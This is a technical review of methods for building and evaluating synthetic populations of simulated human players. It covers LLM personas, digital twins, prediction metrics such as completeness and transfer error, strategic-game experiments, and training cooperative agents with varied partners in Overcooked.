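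Another test, closer to strategic behavior, had two personas argue after a car crash. Personas from the other sources stayed polite and collaborative even if the other driver had badly damaged their car, but some of the evolved personas lost their tempers and refused to hand over their insurance details. An agent that will negotiate with people needs to meet partners like that, although the outcome of the argument had no consequences in this scene.

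### Selecting personas to match a human distribution

The next method uses human answers to choose among existing personas. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, had Llama 3.3 70B write personas from the posts of individual bloggers, Reddit users and Twitter users, and kept more than 160,000 after removing poor ones. A language model then answered a Big Five questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared its answers with those of a million people in 223 countries and regions.

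For each persona, they calculated how common its answers *x* were among people relative to how common they were among the personas:

*w*(*x*) = human density at *x* / persona density at *x*

They kept the 70% of personas with the highest ratios. They then used optimal transport to pair these personas with people so that the total difference between their answers was small. Personas that matched their assigned people poorly got less weight in the final draw.

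The three-type example from earlier shows what each step does. Population B is 34% always-cooperate, 33% tit-for-tat and 33% always-defect, and the human shares are 60%, 35% and 5%. The ratios equal the weights calculated earlier, 1.76, 1.06 and 0.15, so the cut removes only defectors and leaves shares of about 49%, 47% and 4%. The tit-for-tat share is now higher than in the human data, so optimal transport pairs some of these players with people who always cooperate, and the poor match lowers their weight. The final draw therefore moves closer to the human shares.

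Neither step can add the defectors that population A lacks, because both only choose among personas already in the pool. The fixed cut also makes the match worse. A is 63% always-cooperate and 37% tit-for-tat, so the two types have almost equal ratios, 0.952 for always-cooperate and 0.946 for tit-for-tat. Removing the lowest 30% still takes out most of the tit-for-tat players and leaves a population that is 90% always-cooperate. Questionnaire answers vary more smoothly than three types do, so the effect would usually be milder, but a builder should check that the cut improves the match before keeping it.

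Hu and colleagues report that their aligned personas beat existing persona sets on seven datasets, most of them personality or attitude questionnaires. Their tests of other persona sets also show how much personas add to a model's own randomness. Without personas, the average Wasserstein distance between Qwen2.5-72B's answers and people's was 0.41 at a temperature of 0 and 0.37 at a temperature of 1. Ten existing or newly generated persona sets reduced this to between 0.25 and 0.34.

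How closely the population matches people depends on the model that plays the personas. Personas written by Qwen2.5-72B were at a distance of 0.26 from people when the same model played them and 0.31 when Llama 3 70B did. A builder who switches to a newer model therefore has to repeat the alignment. The alignment also matches the population to people only on the answers it uses, so a population with human-like personality scores may still have no free riders. The builder could instead have every persona play a set of games and calculate the ratios from their choices, provided that the pool contains every human type.

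### Training on human choices

Fine-tuning a model on human choices can add behavior that the model would never produce by default. One such fine-tuned model is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025 and Gao and colleagues tried in the 11–20 game. It predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the task and a record of what the participant has done so far. To simulate a person, the builder has Centaur make a choice, adds that choice to the record, and repeats.

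A model trained in this way can produce lasting differences between simulated players without any personas. Suppose it learned from population Y in the ten-round stag hunt, where 60% of people always cooperate and 40% never do. It would learn to cooperate in the first round 60% of the time and then to repeat its previous choice, which is in the record of the game. Its random first move would determine which type it played for the whole game, so a thousand simulated games would reproduce Y's mix of the two types.

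However, a simulated person who starts a new game with an empty record would be assigned a new type, so the same person might cooperate throughout one game and defect throughout the next. The builder can prevent this by carrying each player's record over into the next game.

A varied population can still make each choice more or less often than people do, as Centaur did in the 11–20 game. Each player chooses only once in that game, so the model has no earlier choices to draw on and must predict the frequencies from the instructions alone.

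### Simulations of particular people

A digital twin is a language model that is given one person's record in its prompt and tries to answer as that person would. In principle, twins of a thousand volunteers would reproduce a human population, including its rare types and combinations of behavior. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in 2026, reports an unusually broad test of this idea. Each twin was given its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other matters. Between April and June 2025, the same people took part in 19 new studies, and GPT-4.1, acting as their twins, answered the same questions.

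The researchers scored the twins on 164 outcomes in two main ways. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. Correlation, calculated across people for each outcome, measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too.

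| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn at random, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.014 over having no information, which is less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference between the full record and the demographic facts was not statistically significant. Correlation improved more, but only to 0.197, which means the twins account for about 4% of the variation between people.

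The two scores can differ because a twin may rank people correctly and still predict their answers incorrectly. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. A model that has only their demographics might predict 3 for both, and a model that has their full records might predict 3 and 5. Both models miss each answer by one point, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

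Peng and colleagues identify five distortions:

- The twins varied too little. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They relied on stereotypes. On average, a twin's answers were 13% of the scale away from those of a model that knew only the person's demographics, and 25% away from the person's own.
- They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
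- They leaned toward particular opinions. Twins were more likely than people to think that others can be trusted, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- They were too rational and too well informed, with near-perfect answers to factual questions.

The twins' excess rationality disappeared when the model's training data probably included the experiment. People tend to stay with the default option, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic study but not in a new one. So a twin that behaves like a person in a famous game may be repeating the published result.

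Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but none did better than GPT-4.1, which at a temperature of 0 gave the highest correlation of any setup, 0.232. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur is based on an older Llama model or because of how the researchers formatted the questions.

The records may be part of the problem. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model on the same records, plus other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Using a stronger language model may therefore help little unless the builder also collects more relevant information about each person.

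### Why earlier results looked better

The best-known evidence for digital twins comes from interviews. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built a simulation of each person from the transcript. In 2024, the simulations reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and the figures below come from the repeated analysis.

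Relative accuracy is the simulation's accuracy divided by people's agreement with their own answers two weeks later. With Opus 5.5, the interview simulations matched people's answers 69.4% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 87%. But a model that gave everyone the most common answer to each question would be right 59.3% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 75%. The interviews closed half of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency. Combining the interviews with survey answers raised accuracy to 72.8%, which closed two thirds of the gap.

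The 2024 correlations were also much higher than those of Peng and colleagues, but Park and colleagues calculated the correlation across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. If most people give more in one game than in another, a simulation that assigns everyone the average choice in each game will follow that pattern and earn a high correlation across games, even though it contains no information about which people are more generous.

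Park and colleagues report two correlations between simulated and real choices in five economic games. The first, calculated across games for each person, averaged 0.56 for simulations based on demographics and 0.45 for those based on interviews and surveys. The second, calculated across people within each game, reversed the ranking, with 0.04 for demographics and 0.11 for interviews and surveys. Only the second shows whether a simulation can tell generous people from selfish ones.

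Some of the disagreement between the two studies is real. On attitudes, personal records helped Park and colleagues' simulations much more than Peng and colleagues' twins. The newer model may account for part of this, but the simulations also had an easier task, because they predicted answers to one survey from other answers to the same survey and from interviews on similar topics. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but related ones remained. In the games, where the personal records covered different topics, the simulations' correlations were as low as those of Peng and colleagues' twins.

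### What personal records add in games

The volunteers played for real money in the five games: a dictator game, both roles in a trust game, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides how much to send to a partner, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return.

| | People | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interviews and surveys |
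|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money sent in the trust game | 68% | 54% | 52% |
| Share contributed to the public good | 74% | 56% | 56% |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 64% | 98% | 70% |
| Spread of choices, relative to people's | 1 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the person's choices within a game | 0.44 (same person two weeks later) | 0.04 | 0.11 |

With no information about a person, Claude Opus 5.5 sent half of the money, contributed half and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Personal records moved it well away from this default only in the prisoner's dilemma, where the share of cooperators came close to the human share. But the simulation mostly failed to identify which people cooperated, with a correlation of 0.04. Using a newer model did not make the interview simulations more accurate. Their typical error over the five games was 0.284 of the scale with GPT-4o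 and 0.285 with Opus 5.5.

Failing to identify individuals matters less for a partner population than for a survey. An agent doesn't need to train with copies of particular volunteers, as long as the population contains the same types and combinations of behavior as the human group. The narrow spread is a more serious problem, but much of it may come from missing decision noise rather than missing types.

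A rough calculation separates the two. In the simulations based on interviews and surveys, a spread of 0.55 means a variance about 30% as large as people's. When the researchers ran the simulations twice, the choices in the two runs had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.44 for people two weeks apart. If that correlation gives the share of variance that lasts, then as fractions of the total human variance:

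| | People | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences | 0.44 | 0.84 × 0.30 = 0.25 |
| Everything else | 0.56 | 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.05 |

By this estimate, the simulated people had more than half as much lasting variation as real people but less than a tenth as much noise. The split between lasting variation and noise is approximate, because the figures are averages or medians over five games and some people may have changed their minds in two weeks. It suggests that a builder could restore much of the missing spread by giving the simulated players a realistic error rate.

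Park and colleagues also combined personal records with training on human choices. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the interviews, surveys and game choices of some volunteers and tested it on others. The fine-tuned model was the most accurate of their models on attitudes, at 75.2%. Its error in the games was 0.24, lower than the prompted simulations' 0.27 to 0.29, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. On average, it sent 90% of the money in the trust game and contributed 90% to the public good. A version given only people's demographics made the same choices for every person and had an error of 0.25.

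This behavior improves the error score, much as choosing the most common answer improves the pairwise score described earlier. Suppose 60% of people contribute everything and 40% contribute nothing. Predicting that everyone contributes everything gives an average error of 0.40, while assigning the two choices at random in the correct proportions gives 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

A builder who selected models by their individual errors would therefore pick the one that produces no free riders. To keep free riders in the population, the builder can have the fine-tuned model estimate the probability of each choice and draw each player's choice from those probabilities. In a repeated game, the model would also need to take each player's earlier choices into account, as Centaur does, to avoid producing players who choose at random each round, like X.

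## Predicting play in games and people not used for fitting

Builders of synthetic populations usually have human data from a few games and need to simulate people in a situation that nobody has studied. A synthetic population can closely match the people in those games and still be wrong about other people, or about the same people in another game. A successful test is stronger evidence the more its games or people differ from those in the fitting data.

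### Three tests of rising difficulty

The easiest test uses new people in the same game. For example, someone building a simulated population could randomly split the 108 people who played Arad and Rubinstein's basic 11–20 game in half, fit the population to one half and compare it with the other. A harder test uses a new game from the same family, such as the variant in which 20 can also win the bonus. The hardest test uses a game from a different family, such as a public goods game.

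A random split of one dataset tests only how well a model predicts new people, because both halves played the same game under the same instructions. Manning and Horton give an invented example in which people divide $20 with someone else and all offer between $6 and $9. A language model told to offer a random amount in that range would match either half of the data, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. A model told that it is "self-interested but fair" might make the same offers and could also adapt to the smaller sum. Data from a $5 game can therefore distinguish between two instructions that look equally good on a random split of the $20 data.

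As before, all of a person's choices must stay in the same half, or the test doesn't even involve new people.

### When the model has already read the experiment

All three tests can be too easy if the language model's training data includes the published experiments. Even if a builder holds back half of the participants, the training data may include a paper that reports how often all of them chose each option. A variant described in the same paper isn't new to the model either. The digital twins described earlier behaved more like people in a classic study than in a new one, possibly because they were repeating a published result.

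A model may have learned from an experiment even if it can't recite it, so testing recall isn't enough to rule this out. Manning and Horton argue that formal guarantees based on existing data would require data that played no part in building the model, which they consider impossible to ensure in practice.

The safer procedure is to design a new game and record the simulated choices before collecting human ones. This protects a test only once, because after the results are published, developers may include them in the training data of later models.

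### Completeness

A prediction error is hard to judge by itself, because no model can perfectly predict choices that differ between people in the same situation. Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2022) therefore proposed completeness, the share of the possible gain over a naive guess that a model achieves. Liang gives the formula as

Completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

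An analyst who has observed enough choices in each situation can estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that lists the best single prediction for each situation.

Suppose half of a human group are free riders and the other half exactly match what others give. The others give 0, 10 or 20 tokens, equally often, so the group's average replies are 0, 5 and 10. Error is the average squared difference between the prediction and each person's contribution. The naive guess is always 10 tokens, the middle of the range, and has an error of 83.3. The lookup table predicts the average replies and has the lowest achievable error, 41.7. A model that always predicts 5 tokens has an error of 58.3, so its completeness is (83.3 − 58.3) / (83.3 − 41.7) = 60%.

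| Prediction | Average squared error | Completeness | Completeness for the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 tokens | 83.3 | 0% | −75% |
| Always 5 tokens | 58.3 | 60% | −25% |
| Everyone gives half of what the others gave | 41.7 | 100% | 25% |
| One random member of a population with the correct types | 83.3 | 0% | 100% |

The model in the third row is 100% complete even though nobody in the group behaves as it predicts. By contrast, a simulated population with exactly the right types does no better than the naive guess if each member is used to predict what a random person will do.

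The last column uses a version of completeness for populations that Einsiedler (2026) proposes in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*. It compares the predicted and real distributions in each situation by adding up the squared gaps between their cumulative shares. The naive guess is now that every amount from 0 to 20 tokens is equally likely. On this measure, the population with the correct types scores 100% and the model in which everyone gives half scores 25%.

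The two measures also give different results on real data. Einsiedler applied them to 179 people in Zurich who had stated how much various lotteries were worth to them. Expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, had a completeness of 62% for the average person. But even the best-fitting mixture of people who follow that theory reached only 19% for the distribution, because the theory couldn't produce enough variety. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities, scored 97% for the average person and 89% for the distribution.

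Like the distances calculated separately for each game, neither measure detects whether people are consistent from one situation to the next.

Completeness also depends on the naive guess used for comparison. If that guess were 5 tokens instead of 10, the completeness of the model that always predicts 5 would fall from 60% to zero. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) also warns that the score changes with the dataset and the information the model may use. Liang reports that economic models are nearly complete in several settings, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although the result for that game concerns only average cooperation.

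### Restrictiveness

A good fit is weak evidence if the model could have fitted almost anything. Restrictiveness measures how much a model rules out. The analyst draws synthetic datasets from a set of possible ones and checks how closely the model can approximate them (*Theory as data compression*, 2026). The worse the model fits on average, the more restrictive it is. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports restrictiveness alongside completeness, because a model that rules out a lot is of little use if it also rules out what people do.

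Ten simulated players who each always choose a different number from 11 to 20 can be weighted to match any distribution of choices in the 11–20 game. Their restrictiveness in that game is therefore zero, and a perfect match with human choices would not show how people choose.

### Transfer error

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) measure transfer error, the error of a model fitted in one or more settings and tested in another. Because some settings are harder to predict than others, they divide this error by the lowest error that any of the compared models reaches when fitted to the new setting. They also calculate transfer deterioration, the ratio of a model's transfer error to its own error after refitting to the new setting. A high ratio means that collecting new human data would be worthwhile.

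Andrews and colleagues applied these measures to 44 groups of people who had valued lotteries. Flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed economic theories in most groups when the training and test data came from the same group, but the theories were more reliable in new groups. There, the error of cumulative prospect theory was mostly between 1.02 and 2.62 times the best achievable, compared with 1.02 to 6.42 times for a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees.

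The difference nearly disappeared among groups that had valued the same lotteries. The flexible methods therefore did worse on new lotteries than on new people, which supports treating new games as a harder test. But lotteries involve no opponent, so the result might differ in games.

Simulations that rely on estimated types can still predict new people poorly. Einsiedler predicted the distribution of the Zurich group's 2003 valuations using pairs of types that other researchers had estimated from other samples. Predictions using the types from another Zurich sample had a completeness of 57%, those using the Beijing types 10%, and those using both pairs together 70%. Spreading people evenly over the range of plausible parameters also gave 70%, so in this case using the published types offered no advantage. Some of the shortfall may be because these predictions left out decision noise.

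A builder can also work out how much a few past games guarantee about the next one. Suppose the builder has human data from *n* games, fits the model to each game in turn and tests it on all the others. If the next game is a random draw from the same pool of possible games, a result by Andrews and colleagues implies that the new transfer error will be no larger than the worst one so far with a probability of at least

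(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

For five games, this is 67%. A guarantee of 90% takes 19 games, however many people play each one.

### Mixing instructions for different levels of reasoning

Manning and Horton tested simulated players on a long series of new games. In their paper's March 2026 version, they began with ten instructions for GPT-4o, most of them describing a level of reasoning, and chose weights that brought the mixture as close as possible to the 108 human choices in the basic 11–20 game. Five instructions received some weight:

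| Instruction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Vary between levels 1, 2 and 3 | 46.9% |
| Vary between levels 0 to 5 | 33.9% |
| Pick randomly among the lower numbers | 11.4% |
| Take the largest guaranteed amount (level 0) | 6.5% |
| Vary between levels 0 to 4 | 1.3% |

They then kept the weights fixed and had the mixture play Arad and Rubinstein's two variants. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from people to the simulated players, where lower is better.

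| Game | GPT-4o without instructions | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game, used to set the weights | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Equal cost below 20 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Bonus possible at 20 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The researchers then used four new games, changing the range of numbers to 1–10 in three and 1–7 in the other. They registered the design in advance and recorded the simulated choices before collecting those of 955 people online. Divergence from people's choices was 53% to 73% lower for the mixture than for GPT-4o without instructions. This ranking mostly held for other measures of distance, although by Wasserstein distance the uninstructed model was slightly closer to people in one game.

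In two of the new games, the mixture also predicted people better than Arad and Rubinstein's human data did. The most common choice in the new basic game was 8, while the corresponding choice among the Tel Aviv students was 7. Builders who can't collect new data may therefore do better by using a simulation that adapts to the game than by copying the results of an earlier human experiment.

### Why instructions without a theory did not carry over

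Manning and Horton repeated the fitting with three sets of instructions unrelated to strategic reasoning. In one set, GPT-4o played as historical figures, and 89% of the weight went to Julius Caesar. In another, it played as the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, and all the weight went to a single type. Neither mixture came much closer to people's choices than GPT-4o without instructions, even in the game used for fitting. Fitting could only reweight the personas' choices, and they rarely chose the lower numbers that many people did.

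The third set consisted of players who each always chose one number, like the ten in the restrictiveness example. They matched play in the basic game perfectly, but they kept the same frequencies when the rules changed and did worse than uninstructed GPT-4o in both variants. In the 1–10 games, they were instructed to choose numbers that were not allowed.

The level-based instructions avoided both failures because they produced enough variety to fit people and left GPT-4o to work out what a level implied under the new rules. But the experiment doesn't establish that instructions need to be based on a formal theory, because it compared level-based instructions only with irrelevant or completely rigid ones. Ordinary descriptions, such as "someone who decides quickly" or "someone who tries to outguess others", would make a stronger comparison.

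### A test on 1,500 games

Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the points for each choice, and the size and conditions of the bonus. Some games reward both players for choosing the same number, while in others only one of them can win the bonus. The researchers drew 1,500 games nearly at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. The simulated population used the weights from the basic 11–20 game and made 100 choices in each game.

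The researchers scored each method by the average log probability it assigned to the options people chose. A single probability of zero would make that average infinitely bad, so they blended most of the predictions with a 20% weight on a guess that treats all options as equally likely. They left the cognitive hierarchy model unblended because it already includes players who choose at random.

| Method | Probability given by the mixture, relative to this method | People who chose the method's most likely option |
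|---|---|---|
| Weighted mixture | 1 | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 | 16.8% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, average of 1.5 steps | 1.48 | 28.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 30.4% |
| All options equally likely | 1.22 | No single option |

The mixture assigned more probability to people's choices than any other method did. With blending weights between 5% and 30%, its advantage over uninstructed GPT-4o ranged from 1.41 to 1.95.

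These ratios are less impressive than they look, because the other three models did worse than treating all options as equally likely. The mixture did better than that guess by a factor of 1.22. In a typical game, which had about 13 options, this means it gave the option a person chose a probability of roughly 10% instead of 8%.

The cognitive hierarchy and Nash equilibrium were also better than the mixture at predicting the single most likely choice. The mixture did better overall because it spread probability across more of the choices people make. More than half of the participants chose an option to which the equilibrium gave zero probability before blending, but fewer than 6% chose one that no member of the mixture had picked.

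The cognitive hierarchy might have done better with the higher average that Arad and Rubinstein estimated from their basic game. The mixture's weights came from the same data, so using that estimate would have given the two methods more equal information.

Because the games were sampled at random from a family of 883,320, the average results apply to the whole family, apart from sampling error. They don't extend to repeated games or public goods games. GPT-4o is well behind today's models, and anyone using a newer one would have to set the weights again.

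### What the large study can show about types

The study had about three people per game, too few to show how choices are distributed in any one game. If a tenth of people follow a particular rule, a group of three players will include none of them 73% of the time. Three choices are also too few to estimate the lowest achievable error, so we can't calculate completeness, and it is unclear how much better than 1.22 a perfect model could have done.

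Each participant played only once, so even with more people per game the study could not have shown whether the differences between players last. The study supports the claim that the mixture assigns a higher average likelihood to people's choices, but it provides little evidence that the types or their shares are right.

Much of the variety is within each player, because about 82% of the weight went to instructions to vary between levels of reasoning. A player might reason one step ahead in one game and three in the next. An agent that played with such a partner repeatedly could learn less about it than about a person who always reasons two steps ahead.

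The same amount of data could test this if the researchers collected it differently. About 210 people playing 20 games each would also make roughly 4,200 choices. The analyst could then check whether people who reason deeply in some games also do so in others, and whether the simulated players are equally consistent. One obstacle, which Manning and Horton point out, is that many of these games have no clear way to tell which level of reasoning a choice reflects.

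### From dividing money to more complicated games

A smaller experiment by Manning and Horton comes closer to testing new families of games. They gave three GPT-4o players scores from 1 to 10 for self-interest, dislike of inequality and concern for the total payoff, and adjusted the scores to fit human choices in six games where one person chooses between two ways of dividing money. The same three players then played two-stage games, and new three-player games with 494 people. The table gives the average gap between the shares of simulated and human players choosing an option.

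| Games | GPT-4o without instructions | Three fitted players |
|---|---|---|
| Six games used for fitting | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| New three-player games | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The fitted players' error stayed between 0.15 and 0.21, but their advantage over uninstructed GPT-4o shrank in the three-player games because GPT-4o did better there. These players are closer to strategic types than the mixture of reasoning levels is, since each keeps the same preferences from game to game. But all the games are about dividing money, and the comparison used only the overall share choosing each option. The experiment therefore can't show whether a real group contains three such types in equal numbers.

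### Learning from many human or simulated choices

Zhu, Peterson, Enke and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, learning directly from human play in more than 2,000 two-player games with two options per player. As Manning and Horton describe the method, machine learning estimates the parameters of a behavioral model, which then predicts the choices. The behavioral model keeps some of the structure that helped economic theories transfer in the lottery experiments.

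Manning and Horton could not use this approach for their 1,500 games because they had no large, representative set of human choices to train on. They also argue that a conventional machine-learning model would need retraining if a game introduced a new kind of rule, whereas a language model can respond to a written description of the rule. A builder with plenty of data from one family of games may therefore prefer a learned model. For an unfamiliar game, instructing a language model is easier, though the accuracy of its predictions still needs testing.

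Language models can also generate training data for another model. Shapira and Tennenholtz, in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, studied persuasion games, in which one player tries to influence another's decision through written messages. Predictors trained on language models' choices predicted people's choices well and outperformed predictors trained on human data. The predictors trained on language models' choices did much better when those models responded to the history of the interaction as people do.

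This result could occur even if the simulated players did not form a realistic population. If most people stop trusting a partner who has misled them, a predictor trained on simulated players who all do the same will be right about most people and wrong about the few who keep trusting. Before using the simulated players as partners for an agent, a builder would also need to check whether they differ from one another as much as people do in responding to the same history.

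## What partner variety does for the trained agent

Researchers mostly use the cooking game Overcooked to test whether training with varied partners makes an agent better at working with real people. Carroll and colleagues introduced the research version in 2019. Two players move around a grid, carry ingredients to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both receive the same reward for every delivery, and in most kitchens either player can do any of these jobs.

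Since the cooks share every reward, partners differ mainly in skill and habits, not in generosity. In one kitchen, Counter Circuit, the cooks can walk around a central counter or pass ingredients across it. If they walk, they can go clockwise or counterclockwise, but both need to go the same way.

### From copies to varied partners

An agent trained by self-play, with copies of itself as partners, encounters only its own conventions and tends to keep following them when a human partner does something else. Carroll and colleagues got better results with people by training the agent with a clone, a policy that imitates recorded human play.

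In 2021, Strouse, McKee and colleagues tried to get varied partners without recording anyone (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*). They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points and kept three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all 96 partners, whose policies stayed fixed. In a study with 114 people, participants delivered more soup with this agent than with agents trained by self-play or with a clone.

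The agent did worse with people when it trained without the less skilled partners, and its deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. Removing those partners also cut the pool from 96 to 32, which may explain part of the drop. Varying the neural network designs of the 32 skilled partners, while keeping the pool the same size, raised deliveries from 4.7 to 7.0. The same variation did not improve results with the full pool, so extra variety seems to help only when the pool lacks it.

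A third of the 96 partners had no training, which makes the pool very unlike a human group, but training with it produced a better agent than training with the clone. Resemblance to people may still matter, because the clone had learned from only half of the five recorded games per kitchen, and a single clone exposes the agent to only one style of play.

### Sampling new partners with GAMMA

The generative model that Liang and colleagues trained on recorded play is part of a method called GAMMA. It is a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder reads a recorded game and summarizes the player's style as a code *z* of 16 numbers. The decoder takes the code and the game so far, and gives a probability for each possible next action. Training makes the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over games and over the codes that the encoder assigns to them:

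Σₜ ln *p*(*a*ₜ | *z*, game so far) − β × KL( *q*(*z* | game) ‖ *N*(0, *I*) )

The first term is high when the decoder predicts the player's actions *a*ₜ well. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence weighted by β, keeps the distribution of the encoder's codes, *q*, close to a standard normal distribution, *N*(0, *I*), so that a code drawn from the normal distribution is likely to decode into a sensible player.

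For each training game, the software draws a new code, and the decoder plays the partner that code describes. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to score well with whatever partner it gets. Codes between those of two recorded players can produce partners with intermediate styles, so the agent trains with more partners than the recordings contain.

Liang and colleagues also used a small number of human games to make the sampled partners more like people. They encoded the games, averaged the codes and drew new partners from a distribution centered on that average. They also fine-tuned the decoder on the human games. The sampling step moves the center of the distribution closer to the average person, but it doesn't adjust the width to match how much the recorded people differed.

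The 80 people in the study played one-minute games in Counter Circuit and in the kitchen with a choice of onion or tomato soup. The table shows the average team score for agents that trained directly with each set of partners ("direct") and for agents that trained with partners generated from the same source ("GAMMA").

| Source of the training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Two-soup kitchen, direct | Two-soup kitchen, GAMMA |
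|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play partners at three skill levels | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi: partners with incompatible conventions | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP: partners rewarded for acting differently | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Recorded human play | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP partners, shifted toward people | – | 91 | – | 93 |

GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, and six of those gains were statistically significant. The version of GAMMA shifted toward people scored highest in both kitchens. It beat the best agent trained without GAMMA by 20% in Counter Circuit and by 9% in the two-soup kitchen, though the 9% difference was not statistically significant. Liang and colleagues report gains of 60% and 43% in their text, which don't match their scores.

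The CoMeDi partners never used tomatoes in the two-soup kitchen, and this missing strategy may have lowered the score of the agent trained with them. That agent beat the one trained with mixed-skill self-play partners by 31 points in Counter Circuit but trailed it by 7 in the two-soup kitchen.

Strouse and colleagues found that training with mixed-skill partners produced a better agent than training with a clone of human play, but here the agent trained with the clone scored higher, by 27 points in one kitchen and 51 in the other. This study used a smaller mixed-skill pool, with 24 partners instead of 96, and only the two hardest kitchens. Varied partners can evidently train a better or worse agent than human-like ones, depending on how good each set is.

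The best evidence that training with partners closer to people helps the agent comes from comparing the two agents that used MEP partners with GAMMA. Shifting the partners toward people raised the score from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit and from 88 to 93 in the two-soup kitchen. If the scores are treated as independent, these gains are about 2.8 and 1.2 standard errors, so only the first is clearly more than chance. The shift also changed the decoder, so the gain may come from more realistic individual partners rather than a more realistic mix.

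Fitting a model too closely to a small human sample can lower scores. In an earlier round of tests with people, fine-tuning only the decoder on human games led to a score of 104 in the two-soup kitchen, while fine-tuning the encoder as well led to 34. Liang and colleagues think the second model overfitted to the few human games it had.

### Searching for partners the agent handles badly

Random sampling spends much of the training on partners the agent can already work with. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, therefore added a second program, the adversary, that searches the space of codes for difficult partners. It looks for codes with high regret:

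regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the agent

Suppose one partner scores 100 with its own copy and 40 with the agent, while another stands in a corner and scores zero with everyone. The adversary picks the first partner because its regret, the gap between the two scores, is 60, while the second's is zero. An adversary that selected partners only for low scores would pick the second, which can teach the agent nothing useful. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried such an adversary, it settled on partners that stood still in a corner. The researchers also kept the decoder fixed, so the adversary could choose among cooperative styles but couldn't teach a partner to sabotage the game.

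In a study with 40 people, the resulting agent scored 38% higher in the two-soup kitchen than the agent trained with MEP partners and GAMMA. Their scores did not differ significantly in Counter Circuit, which Chaudhary and colleagues attribute to both agents being close to the best possible score. The study did not include the version of GAMMA shifted toward people, which had outscored the plain version by 10 points in Counter Circuit in the earlier study.

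This method deliberately trains the agent with partner types in different proportions from those found among people. It uses no human games, and difficult partners appear as often as is useful for the adversary's objective. The gain in the two-soup kitchen is therefore evidence that a population can move away from human proportions and still produce an agent that works better with people, at least when the starting population wasn't fitted to human proportions either.

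### Partners written by language models

GAMMA can only recombine behavior found in its recordings. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language models to invent the partners. Gemini 3 Flash reads a description of the game and proposes many more styles of play than needed, such as specializing in loading the pot. It then selects the best and turns each into a short program. *POPGEN* runs the program, Gemini 3 Flash judges whether the resulting behavior fits the intended style, and Gemini 3 Pro suggests corrections. This repeats until the program fits often enough or the attempts run out. On average, the finished partners behaved as described in 66% of test runs.

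The October 2026 paper compares agents trained with four such partners to agents trained by four older methods. The table gives average team rewards, with standard deviations over five training runs.

| Game | PopGen partners | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting at one of four landmarks | 1.70 ± 0.56 | 1.56 ± 0.39 |
| Collecting food together | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.81 ± 0.04 |
| Hunting prey together | 1.59 ± 0.08 | 1.30 ± 0.17 |
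| Overcooked | 121 ± 59 | 86 ± 31 |

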